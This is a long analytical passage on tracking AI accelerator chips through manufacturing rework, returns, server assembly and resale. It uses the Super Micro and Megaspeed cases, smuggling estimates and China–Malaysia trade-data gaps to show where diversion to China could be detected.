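Factory rejects sometimes reach customers. In Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market*, Nitza Basoco of the test-equipment maker Teradyne recalls customers of a previous employer returning faulty devices. That employer found that the devices had already failed a test somewhere in the supply chain, and that somebody had picked them up and sold them anyway. Basoco doesn't name the device, and nothing suggests it was an AI accelerator. The failed test was on record, but apparently nobody had recorded what happened to the parts afterwards.

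Rework causes a different problem because it turns recorded failures into good output. Suppose the packaging plant repairs or retests its 3,093 failed packages and 600 of them pass. It should move the 600 from failures to good output, which gives 100,600 accelerators and 2,493 failures. If it adds them to the output but forgets to reduce the failures, the account will show 103,693 packages from 103,093 starts. The plant will seem to have gained 1,200 dies and 4,800 HBM stacks, which an inspector would notice. If the plant never records the second test, the balance stays at zero while 600 working accelerators remain on the books as scrap. An inspector could find them only by counting and retesting the rejects.

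The plant can avoid both errors by keeping one entry per package and changing its status from failed to good, instead of tallying failures and passes separately. Server assemblers need the same rule, because a tally of installations will count an accelerator twice if they move it from a faulty board to another.

### Returns from data centres

Many accelerators that qualify for return can still run. Nvidia's accelerators, called graphics processing units (GPUs), can replace a faulty row of memory with a spare one. Under Nvidia's *RMA Policy*, a customer may return a GPU if, for example, a new fault appears in a block of memory where the GPU has already replaced eight rows, and a diagnostic program confirms the problem. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, examined memory faults on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois.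 After 43% of failed row replacements, the GPU isolated the error and stayed usable until the next maintenance.

Some returned GPUs may still work. *GPU Hardware Failure*, a support page from the server vendor Exxact, warns that faulty motherboards, slots and power supplies often make a GPU look dead.

Several companies may record the same return. Under Nvidia's *GPU Expert Support* terms, customers arrange hardware replacements through the server maker. The data centre, the server maker and Nvidia could therefore each report the same failed accelerator, and an authority that added up their reports would count three. Replacements may also be refurbished, as Nvidia's three-year warranty on its own-brand graphics cards allows. If suppliers do the same with data-centre accelerators, one chip can appear in two shipments, and total shipments can exceed the number of chips made.

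The more serious gap arises when a data centre writes off a failed unit and nobody records its arrival anywhere else. The account would look the same whether the unit was in storage, at a recycler or in another country.

### How many accelerators fail

The most useful recent figures come from Meta's *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), which reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Meta's researchers traced about 32% of these to the GPU's memory, processor or cooling contact. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs, with eight per server, would have about 10,500 interruptions a year, including 3,300 from faulty GPUs. For a single job on 100,000 GPUs, the researchers expect a failure every 18 minutes, nearly three times that rate.

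Other sources give very different rates. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report of monthly hardware failure rates of 2–5%, with many failures needing vendor repair. On Delta, serious memory errors affected only six of 848 GPUs in 855 days, mostly during initial testing. By contrast, *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg, cites industry sources who said an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair.

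| Source | What it counts | Implied number a year for 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | GPUs with serious memory errors | 300 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions from faulty GPUs | 3,300 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 100,000 GPUs | The same, if the 32% share holds | 9,200 |
| IBM, cited in *ReviveMoE* | Server failures of any kind, if the rate is per eight-GPU server | 3,000–7,500 |
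| Industry sources in BNN Bloomberg | GPUs needing repair | 20,000–50,000 |

None of these figures is a count of replacements. One bad machine can stop a job repeatedly, and Meta's researchers traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven servers. If all GPU faults recurred that often, 3,300 interruptions would mean only about 630 faulty GPUs. Error logs are an even worse guide, since a single GPU produced 99% of the 38,905 memory errors of one kind that Delta recorded. The repair figure probably reflects chips that have run around the clock for years without support from the manufacturer.

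For a well-run fleet of 100,000 chips, 600 to 3,300 replacements a year seems a reasonable working range. At that rate, the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Epoch AI estimates exist worldwide would need roughly 120,000 to 670,000 replacements a year. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a central estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024. Returns are therefore too numerous for an authority to ignore.

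Operators have better numbers. According to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), Meta tracks how often it swaps hardware in its GPU fleets, which is close to what an authority would need. Other internal records would need cleaning. The repair tickets from a ByteDance cluster in *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) identify the GPU, the fault and the time, but give a closing time only when one is available, and almost half of the tickets concern software. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of 504 Nvidia B200s, notes that operators also take servers out of use as a precaution, so a list of withdrawn servers may include some that aren't broken.

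Nvidia's warranty spending provides a rough outside check on how many accelerators it replaces. Its accounts for the quarter ending July 26, 2026 show that it used $401 million of its provision for returns and warranties, up from $156 million a year earlier. That is about 1.6% of the costs and 0.45% of the revenue of the segment that includes data-centre products. The share of costs is the better guide to replacements, because each one costs Nvidia what it costs to make, not what it sells for. If all of the $401 million had paid for replacement accelerators, Nvidia would have replaced at least 1.6 for every 100 it sold that quarter.

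These totals can change abruptly for innocent reasons. Warranty Week's *U.S. Semiconductor Warranty Expenses* (2026) puts Nvidia's warranty claims at $894 million in 2025, eleven times the 2024 figure, and attributes the increase to the AI boom. Claims at the server builder Super Micro rose by 74% to $95 million, and Warranty Week (2026) found no explanation in the company's financial reports. Growth in AI sales may well explain that increase too, but an authority would need to know how many units the claims covered to confirm it.

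### Repair and resale of restricted chips

In July 2025, about a dozen small companies in China were repairing advanced Nvidia chips, according to two of them in Shenzhen that spoke to Reuters. They mostly handled H100s and A100s. The United States had banned sales of the H100 to China before its launch. One firm said it repaired up to 500 AI chips a month and had a testing room that could hold 256 servers. The other said it could repair up to 200 chips a month.

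Together these two firms could repair 8,400 chips a year. If each chip needs repair every two to five years, that implies the two firms serve a stock of 17,000 to 42,000 chips. The estimate is loose, because the firms reported their own capacity and some of the A100s would have reached China legally before the ban, but it fits other evidence of large-scale smuggling. US rules bar Nvidia from repairing or replacing restricted products in China, so these repairs do not appear in its warranty records.

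Repairs can also break the link between a chip and its records. Gamers Nexus' 2025 video investigation *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* describes Chinese repair shops that salvage working chips from the dead circuit boards of restricted GPUs and fit more memory than Nvidia's own products have. A record that the board was scrapped would then not show whether the chip was still in use. The investigators also interviewed a US-based buyer who removed GPUs from video cards and shipped them to Chinese companies.

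Operators also remove working chips from data centres to replace them with faster ones. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 128-GPU cluster that the team built entirely from second-hand parts and used for a year to run language models. They bought its Nvidia V100s for about $200 each in 2024. By March 2026 the price was about $60, down from $10,000 at launch. An owner may value such a chip at nothing in its books, but the chip account should include it until it is destroyed.

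### Whether returns or scrap have been a smuggling route

The evidence for this is weak. The repair shops show that restricted chips reach China and that broken ones are worth fixing, but the chips may all have worked when they arrived. Basoco's case shows that rejects can return to the market, though not that AI chips have done so. The replica servers in the Super Micro case are perhaps the closest parallel, since non-working hardware allegedly replaced working hardware in a count.

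Documented smuggling has mostly taken simpler routes. CNAS bases its estimate on two of them, shell companies that buy from resellers and cloud companies set up as fronts to place larger orders. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes shell companies and false paperwork in four US federal cases since 2025. A smuggler who can buy new servers through a shell company has little reason to collect broken accelerators a few at a time, though that could change if governments make new servers harder to divert. Returns may also have received less attention, since owners are unlikely to worry about a missing broken chip.

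### Keeping written-off chips in the account

The nuclear rules on waste are a good model for scrapped chips. The IAEA has separate categories for waste that a plant has disposed of in a form unsuitable for further nuclear use (measured discards) and waste that the plant considers unrecoverable for now but keeps in storage (retained waste). If the plant later recovers retained waste, it has to report that the material is back in the inventory. Inspections end only when the material has been used up, is too diluted for any nuclear use, or is too hard to recover.

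A chip authority could likewise keep a separate scrap account for failed dies, packages and accelerators. A unit would leave the account only through recorded repair or witnessed destruction. Failed accelerators are easier to measure than plutonium waste like Tokai's because inspectors can count them exactly. But inspectors can't tell by looking whether an accelerator recorded as failed still works.

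Low repair prices are a good reason to insist that scrapped chips be destroyed. One of the Shenzhen firms charged $1,400–2,800 to fix a GPU, while Cao and colleagues list a second-hand H100 at $18,500, so a repairable H100 may be worth most of the price of a working one. The witness should see the chip package destroyed, since a smashed circuit board can still hold a working chip.

Until then, the data centre or its supplier would keep the dead part so that an inspector could read its identifier and test it again. Suppliers may already have some of the test results. According to an older Nvidia guide, the company aims to reproduce and confirm the failure in each return. A returned unit that passes a retest should go back on the list of working chips, but it isn't proof of fraud, because many faults come and go or lie elsewhere in the server.

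For returns, the strongest control is probably a one-for-one exchange by serial number. The supplier records which failed accelerator each replacement is for, and the exchange stays open until the failed one arrives. Suppose a fleet of 100,000 receives 3,300 replacements in a year, 1,800 of them new and 1,500 refurbished. The account for failed units might look like this:

| | Accelerators |
|---|---|
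| Opening stock of failed units | 200 |
| Received from data centres | 3,200 |
| Repaired, or found to be working, and reissued | 1,500 |
| Destroyed in front of a witness | 1,400 |
| Closing stock of failed units | 500 |
| Unexplained difference | 0 |

Data centres have yet to return 100 failed units, and the authority knows their serial numbers. The 1,800 new accelerators also equal the sum of the 1,400 units destroyed, the 300 added to the stock of failed units and the 100 not yet returned. Without the exchange records, those 1,800 would look like growth in the fleet.

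Repairs belong in the same record because they can make a genuine chip look suspicious. Nvidia can permanently switch off faulty memory channels in some GPUs to avoid a return, but it warns that this alters the measurements used in attestation, a check that a GPU's hardware and software are in their expected state. A GPU repaired this way may fail the check if it runs older drivers, even though nobody has tampered with it.

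Limits on write-offs are the weakest of these controls because failure rates are uncertain. If the authority let an operator with 100,000 accelerators write off 3,300 a year without inspection and only 600 failed, 2,700 working ones could be diverted, enough for 37 of Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks. It would be safer to require evidence for every write-off and use the limit only to decide when inspectors should visit. The authority could base the limit on the operator's own swap rate in earlier years and the rates of other operators with the same accelerator model.

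## Following chips through server assembly to the buyer

Tracking returns and replacements requires knowing who holds each accelerator. This gets harder once the accelerators leave the packaging plant, because dozens of companies build them into servers and many more distribute, lease or resell those servers.

### From package to rack

One factory usually mounts the accelerators on circuit boards. A second may build the boards into servers, and a third may fit the servers into racks with switches, power supplies and cooling. Nvidia's standard server design puts eight accelerators on one board, which server makers buy as a unit. Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks hold eighteen servers with four accelerators each.

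The owner of the accelerators during this work depends on the contract.

| Arrangement | Owner during assembly | Who sells the finished server |
|---|---|---|
| A server maker buys boards and sells under its own brand | Server maker | Server maker or a distributor |
| A cloud company orders servers from an ODM, which buys the accelerators | ODM | ODM |
| A cloud company buys the accelerators and sends them to an ODM (consignment) | Cloud company | ODM, which charges only for the rest of the server |

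Under consignment, thousands of accelerators can pass through an ODM's factory without appearing in its purchases or sales. This is another reason for the accounting areas to follow custody rather than ownership. Conversely, a distributor may buy servers and have the factory ship them directly to the customer, so it owns them for a while but never has them in stock to count.

Most of the large assemblers are Taiwanese, and they have spread their factories across several countries, partly to be near American customers. The table lists the main assemblers in 2026 and some of the places where they build servers.

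| Assembler | Headquarters | Server plants include |
|---|---|---|
| Foxconn | Taiwan | Taiwan, Mexico, Texas |
| Quanta | Taiwan | Taiwan, California, Tennessee, Thailand |
| Wistron | Taiwan | Taiwan, Mexico, Texas |
| Wiwynn, a Wistron affiliate | Taiwan | Taiwan, Mexico, Malaysia |
| Inventec | Taiwan | Taiwan, Mexico |
| Super Micro | California | California, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Malaysia |

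Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise also sell many AI servers, but contract manufacturers build a large share of them. A Dell server may have come from a Taiwanese company's plant, so Dell and that company could both report it.

When assembly is subcontracted, adding up every plant's receipts can count the same accelerator more than once. Suppose 60,000 of the 100,000 hypothetical accelerators go through a board factory and then a separate server factory, while the other 40,000 go through only one plant. The receipts would total 160,000. The authority can avoid this double counting by drawing up a balance for each site and matching each shipment to a receipt.

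Servers also hold different numbers of accelerators. The 100,000 accelerators might end up in 800 racks of 72, 5,000 servers of eight and 600 servers of four. If a clerk records 100 of the four-accelerator servers as eight-accelerator ones, the account overcounts by 400, enough to hide a real loss of that size. Some buyers order servers with empty slots and add accelerators later, so even an accurate list of server models may give the wrong number of chips.

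After the first sale, a server may go to a distributor, a cloud company, a leasing firm or a second-hand dealer, and each move may take it to another country. Customs records of these moves may also conflict. In a 2025 fraud case over servers sent from Singapore to Malaysia, Singapore's law minister said that investigators had "no visibility beyond our borders" and had asked Malaysia and the United States for information, according to a transcript from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs. A national account would also stop at the border unless other countries shared their figures.

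### The Super Micro case

The largest diversion case so far concerns servers that an assembler sold to a customer. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged an outside broker and two senior people at a server maker with conspiring to send the company's servers to China without a licence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* refers to the company only as "the U.S. Manufacturer". Fortune (2026) identified it as Super Micro and reported the company's statement that prosecutors had not named it or its chief executive in the indictment.

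According to prosecutors, the defendants directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Many of the servers went from US factories to the manufacturer's site in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false documents naming Company-1 as the final user so that the manufacturer would approve the orders. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants deceived inspectors.

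Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice puts a value on only part of the alleged diversion, at least $510 million worth of servers between late April and mid-May 2025, though some accounts treat the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled. Prosecutors also allege that Company-1 had no capacity to store or use so many servers, and that most of those it ordered at the defendants' direction went to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 accelerators. At the same average price, $510 million would buy about 16,000 accelerators, all allegedly diverted in about three weeks.

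On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei Shao, in a revised indictment. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) connects the case to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

| Defendant | Alleged role | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan Liaw | Co-founder and senior executive of the server maker, who arranged the orders | Pleaded not guilty, awaiting trial |
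| Ruei-Tsang Chang | General manager in its Taiwan office | At large |
| Ting-Wei Sun | Outside broker and "fixer" | Pleaded guilty in October |
| Shuwei Shao | Businessman who ordered servers through his own companies | At large |

China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists the four counts Sun admitted, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice. Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but it doesn't establish how many servers reached China or what Liaw knew.

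The alleged fraud did not require anyone to falsify a count at the assembler. Super Micro received accelerators, built servers, shipped them and got paid. If prosecutors are right, its records misstated who would use the servers, but the quantities could still have been accurate. Comparing the accelerators Super Micro received with those it shipped would have shown no discrepancy. The same comparison at Company-1 would have shown tens of thousands of accelerators missing, if someone had checked that the servers in its warehouse were real.

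### The gap at Megaspeed

Megaspeed's case is unusual because the public evidence already looks like a materials balance. Epoch AI quotes press reporting that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites that were equivalent to some 86,000. With no opening stock and no recorded shipments or losses, the balance is

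0 + 136,000 − 0 − 0 − 86,000 = 50,000.

That is 37% of everything Megaspeed imported, or 6,250 servers with eight accelerators each. It is far too large to be the result of a few clerical errors, but several innocent explanations could account for at least part of it.

The two counts may have different dates. Megaspeed's imports averaged roughly 4,500 a month over about thirty months. At a steady rate, the catalogue would have to be eleven months older than the import figure to explain the whole gap. Deliveries to a growing company tend to speed up, so a smaller difference might be enough. But Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, which should have slowed deliveries. The later Nvidia made its catalogue, the less of the gap timing can explain.

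Some GPUs may also have been in transit or in warehouses that Nvidia didn't visit. Megaspeed could have returned faulty ones or sold others to customers allowed to have them. Returns and sales would both count as shipments in the balance, and Megaspeed should have the paperwork for them.

The unit of count could also matter. The 86,000 figure was converted from counts of servers and racks, so a wrong number of GPUs per machine would change it. Nvidia's B200 has two dies in one package, and in 2025 Nvidia named a planned rack after its number of dies instead of packages. If import records had listed 50,000 of the catalogued B200s as two GPUs each, the gap would disappear. Nothing public suggests this happened, but it would be easy to check against the invoices.

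Megaspeed says it takes export controls seriously and has cooperated with US inspections. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census is the right response to this kind of gap because it replaces a converted figure with a physical count. It will be convincing only if the firm checks the serial numbers it finds against the suppliers' lists, rather than relying on a total from Megaspeed, and reports where any missing GPUs went.

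The U.S. Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026) explains that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and checked Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean officials that June. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Singapore's police and customs officers have been examining server purchases by Megaspeed and other companies since February 2025, including whether servers exported to Malaysia later went elsewhere. In February 2026, the police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence.

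In late November 2026, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send them US technology and will normally not get one. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion without stating that any had occurred. Prosecutors went further in the December indictment, alleging that Shao, Liaw and Chang diverted servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, including some with ties to the Chinese military, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Megaspeed is not a defendant.

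These allegations may not explain the missing 50,000. The server maker put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in early 2025, according to the prosecutors' account in Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers, while texting that Megaspeed was the real buyer. If the Japanese company was the buyer on paper, those servers might never have appeared among Megaspeed's imports, so their loss could not show up in Megaspeed's balance. They would belong in the Japanese company's balance, and an authority that drew up balances only for companies it already suspected would miss them.

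In early December, Nvidia's chief executive told lawmakers that the company had found no evidence of Megaspeed diverting its chips, but promised to find out what had happened. A large unexplained difference and a criminal investigation make diversion a serious possibility, but nobody has publicly traced the 50,000 GPUs to China.

### How many chips have reached China

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. It represents about 466,000 actual chips, because a chip faster than the H100 counts as more than one. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

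Smuggled chips are diverted from a legitimate supply chain and end up with users in China, so Epoch AI estimated their number from both ends. For the diversion estimate, it collected allegations from indictments and journalism covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that count to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled it up to include undetected cases, assuming that about a quarter of diversion is detected.

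A rough version of this calculation starts with three-quarters of the Super Micro entry, half of the Megaspeed entry and all of the others, or about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Subtracting a fifth for inaccurate reporting and dividing by a detection rate of 25% gives about 610,000, compared with Epoch AI's median of 530,000 for this side. A detection rate of 80% would lower the rough estimate to about 190,000, and a rate of 10% would raise it to 1.5 million. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from guessing how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not apply to chip smuggling.

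Epoch AI estimated resale volume by multiplying the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sells. Selling restricted chips is legal within China, so journalists can find the vendors and ask about their stock. Typical values for 2024 are about 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each, for a total of 120,000. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which would raise the total to about 146,000. For both years combined, the full resale model gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents.

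The medians of 530,000 and 700,000 are close, given how wide the intervals are, which is somewhat reassuring because indictments and market reports are different kinds of evidence. But both estimates rely heavily on judgement, and the resale estimate takes its 2024 vendor numbers and most of its sales volumes from the earlier CNAS estimate. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, also starting from the CNAS figure for 2024. The agreement among the three is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

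Super Micro and Megaspeed together account for more than 80% of the chips in Epoch AI's case list and nearly 90% of the computing power. Without Megaspeed, the rough calculation falls from 610,000 to about 430,000, so an unexplained difference at one company contributes more than a quarter of the result. Epoch AI allows for this by including the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing. If the census finds all 50,000 GPUs, the diversion estimate should fall noticeably.

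Events since April point mostly the other way. Sun's guilty plea strengthens the evidence for the Super Micro entry, and the alleged order through a Japanese company could add more than 1,000 servers, if the list doesn't already include them. In July, the Singapore Police Force (2026) announced further charges against four people and new charges against four companies, three of them in the Aperia group, which Epoch AI lists with about 10,000 chips. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* mentions charges over another 917 smuggled servers. At eight accelerators per server, that would be about 7,300 accelerators, but the server count alone doesn't establish how many each server held.

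### Where the gap would appear

The example of the hypothetical accelerators shows where a diversion like the one prosecutors allege at Company-1 would show up in an account. Suppose assemblers ship 99,600 accelerators in a quarter, some directly to buyers and some through resellers, and keep 400 that failed. One buyer is a front company that sends 2,000 accelerators to a forbidden user. Inspectors then count the accelerators that all the buyers hold.

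| Who holds the accelerators | Opening stock | Made or received | Shipped | Closing stock, including failed units | Unexplained difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging plants | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Server assemblers | 20,000 | 100,000 | 99,600 | 20,400 | 0 |
| Distributors and resellers | 5,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Buyers | 300,000 | 99,600 | 0 | 397,600 | 2,000 |

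The die and memory accounts also come to zero, because all the parts went into accelerators that the plants declared. Better yield figures or more frequent foundry reports would make no difference. The only gap is in the buyers' row, and it shows up because somebody counted the buyers' stock. If the account ended with the assemblers, the authority would see 99,600 properly documented sales.

The reseller's row comes to zero even if the reseller is part of the scheme, as long as it reports the sale to the front company. If it instead sold the accelerators to a company outside the reporting system, the account would show an ordinary shipment and no gap, and the authority would know only the name of the last company on the list.

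### Whether assembly is the weakest stage

Assembly is the production stage where chips are hardest to count. It involves more companies and sites than the earlier stages, the same accelerator can go through several plants, and the number of accelerators per machine varies. Plants also keep spare accelerators and replace failed ones, which gives a dishonest employee opportunities to take a few. The Super Micro case shows that an assembler's senior staff may be involved in diversion, and they are well placed to invent a plausible customer.

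But most known diversions happened after the assembler had finished its work. Epoch AI notes that all the diversion cases it knows of went through middlemen. The alleged Super Micro scheme relied on a false customer, and the Megaspeed discrepancy is between what the buyer imported and what Nvidia found at the buyer's sites. Neither case includes an allegation that an assembler under-reported how many servers it built. An assembler would have little reason to do so if it could sell the same servers openly to a front company.

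This evidence is biased because prosecutors and journalists find cases by following sales, brokers and advertisements. An assembler that recorded working accelerators as failed and sold them privately would leave fewer such traces, and no authority currently compares assemblers' receipts with their shipments. Small losses at assembly could therefore be more common than the public cases suggest. Large losses seem less likely, since accelerators cost tens of thousands of dollars each and their owner has a strong reason to notice when thousands disappear.

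On balance, the weaker point is after assembly, with resellers and buyers. The assembler's figures are still essential because they are usually the last ones from a large company with good stock records, and they show how many accelerators the buyers should have. The assembler's record of quantities is probably more reliable than its record of customers. In the Super Micro case, the quantities could have been completely accurate even if, as prosecutors allege, the customer records were false for most of the $2.5 billion in orders.

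## Using customs and revenue figures as a rough check

An authority that cannot see company records can still look for signs of diversion in public trade statistics. When a server crosses a border, one country may record an export and the other an import. Economists call two countries' records of the same trade flow mirror statistics. If a shipper hides a server from one customs office and declares it to the other, the two records will differ.

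Smugglers sending chips to China through Malaysia or Singapore have a reason to make false export declarations there, because an honest one would be evidence of a breach of US rules. The buyer in China has less to hide, because selling restricted chips is legal there. It is therefore suspicious when China records more imports from a country than that country records as exports to China.

### How to compare the two records

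Customs offices worldwide classify goods with the same six-digit codes, but none is specific to AI accelerators. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses code 854231, for processors and controllers, as a stand-in for AI chips, and code 847180, for computer equipment not covered by other codes, as a stand-in for servers. Under those codes, the world imported $304 billion of chips and $35 billion of servers in 2023. The chip figure includes processors for phones and cars. The server figure is probably too low because companies can also declare servers as "processing units" under 847150. An analyst comparing two countries' figures should add up several codes and use the same ones for both.

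A mirror comparison has to start from each country's own figures. OEC takes its data from BACI, whose compilers reconcile the exporter's and importer's figures into a single value for each flow. That suits most economic research, but it removes the gap an investigator is looking for.

Suppose the 2,000 accelerators diverted in the running example travel from country A to country B in servers worth $35,000 per accelerator, or $70 million in total. That quarter, B records $500 million of server imports from A, and A records $370 million of exports to B.

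| Step | B's imports ($ million) | A's exports ($ million) | Gap ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | 500 | 370 | 130 |
| Take freight and insurance out of the import value | 490 | 370 | 120 |
| Match shipments that left in one quarter and arrived in another | 490 | 375 | 115 |
| Add servers that A made and sent to B through a third country | 490 | 400 | 90 |
| Subtract the usual gap | | | 70 |

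The first correction adjusts for freight and insurance, which countries usually include in the value of imports but not exports. The third-country correction deals with re-exports. If country A sends servers to country B through a trading hub, A may record the hub as the destination, while B records A as the country of origin.

The last correction, for the usual unexplained gap between the two countries' figures, is the hardest. Here that gap is $20 million, so the analyst subtracts it. If the usual gap could be anything from zero to $40 million, the excess is between $50 million and $90 million, or roughly 1,400 to 2,600 accelerators. The analyst can estimate the usual gap from earlier years, from trade in similar goods such as laptops, or from B's server imports from A's neighbours. None of these is ideal, because AI servers are new and expensive, and trade in them has grown very fast.

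### The gap between Malaysia and China

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian trade figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Freight can't explain this $3.2 billion gap. Even if freight made up 5% of the Chinese figure, the gap would still be about $3 billion.

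Malaysia required permits for these exports for less than six months of those two years. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains* (2025) reports that the trade ministry began requiring a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance US AI chips in July 2025. Before then, a shipper who left servers off Malaysia's export records was more likely to be hiding them from the United States, or from the company that had sold them, than from Malaysian licensing officers.

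Smugglers kept trying to use the route after the rule came in. On June 5, 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips in the free trade zone. The shipper had declared them as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October, officers there seized another 30 servers, declared as electric components. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of AI chips* (2026) reports that customs suspected a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including these two. Officials said the servers came from one Asian country and were bound for another, but named neither.

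If smugglers regularly declare servers as components, Malaysia's recorded exports of components to China should exceed China's recorded imports of them. A surplus in components that matched the shortfall in servers would point to misdeclared goods, though an honest disagreement over classification would produce the same pattern. If the servers only passed through the free zone, they might not appear in Malaysia's export figures under any code.

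Monthly figures from before and after July 2025, when permits became compulsory, could also help explain the gap. If Malaysia's recorded exports rose to meet China's imports, much of the earlier gap probably came from poor record-keeping. If China's imports from Malaysia fell instead, some of the trade had probably been illicit, though it could have moved to another country rather than stopped. A gap that stayed the same would suggest that the rule had little effect on how shippers declared their goods.

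### Turning dollars into chips

The number of accelerators in $3.2 billion of servers depends on the price, so the table applies four average prices to the whole gap. The first two come from Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases. The other two come from the values Malaysian customs put on the seized servers, converted at October's exchange rate and assuming eight accelerators per server.

| Basis for the price | Price per accelerator | Accelerators in $3.2 billion |
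|---|---|---|
| Servers in the Super Micro case | $31,000 | 102,000 |
| Megaspeed's reported imports | $34,000 | 95,000 |
| Servers seized in June 2026 | $22,000 | 143,000 |
| Servers seized in October 2026 | $51,000 | 63,000 |

About 100,000 chips is a reasonable central figure, roughly a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate of all chips smuggled to China through 2025. The figure is uncertain because the servers seized in October were worth more than twice as much each as those seized in June, possibly because they held newer chips or more of them.

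Markups add to the uncertainty. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If the importers declared prices with a 50% markup, the 102,000 accelerators in the first row would fall to about 68,000. Every row is also based on the assumption that all the missing servers held AI accelerators, which is unlikely because companies also build ordinary servers in Malaysia.

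### Innocent explanations for the Malaysian gap

Legal trade could explain part of the gap between Chinese and Malaysian records. By Epoch AI's count, China imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 accelerators before the United States blocked their sale. If some of them were built into servers in Malaysia, China could correctly have recorded those servers as Malaysian. Malaysia should have recorded the exports too, but if the servers travelled through Singapore or Hong Kong, it may have listed those places as the destination.

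An analyst can test this by adding up Malaysia's server exports to China, Hong Kong and Singapore. If the total falls far short of $3.8 billion, indirect shipping can't explain the gap. If it exceeds $3.8 billion, indirect shipping could explain the whole gap, but the analyst would still need to know how many of the servers sent to Hong Kong and Singapore stayed there or went on to other countries.

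Country of origin could also hide smuggling. China generally lists imports under the country where the goods were made, so a server built in Taiwan and smuggled through Malaysia may appear in Chinese statistics as Taiwanese and so add nothing to the Malaysian gap. The actual value of smuggling through Malaysia could be higher or lower than $3.2 billion.

Smuggling still seems likely to explain a substantial part of the gap. China recorded more than Malaysia, as one would expect if exporters were hiding servers, and the seizures confirm that shippers have lied about servers on this route. But the seizures were in 2026, after the period Juniewicz studied, and the 102 servers were worth about $25 million, less than 1% of the gap.

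### Why honest records disagree

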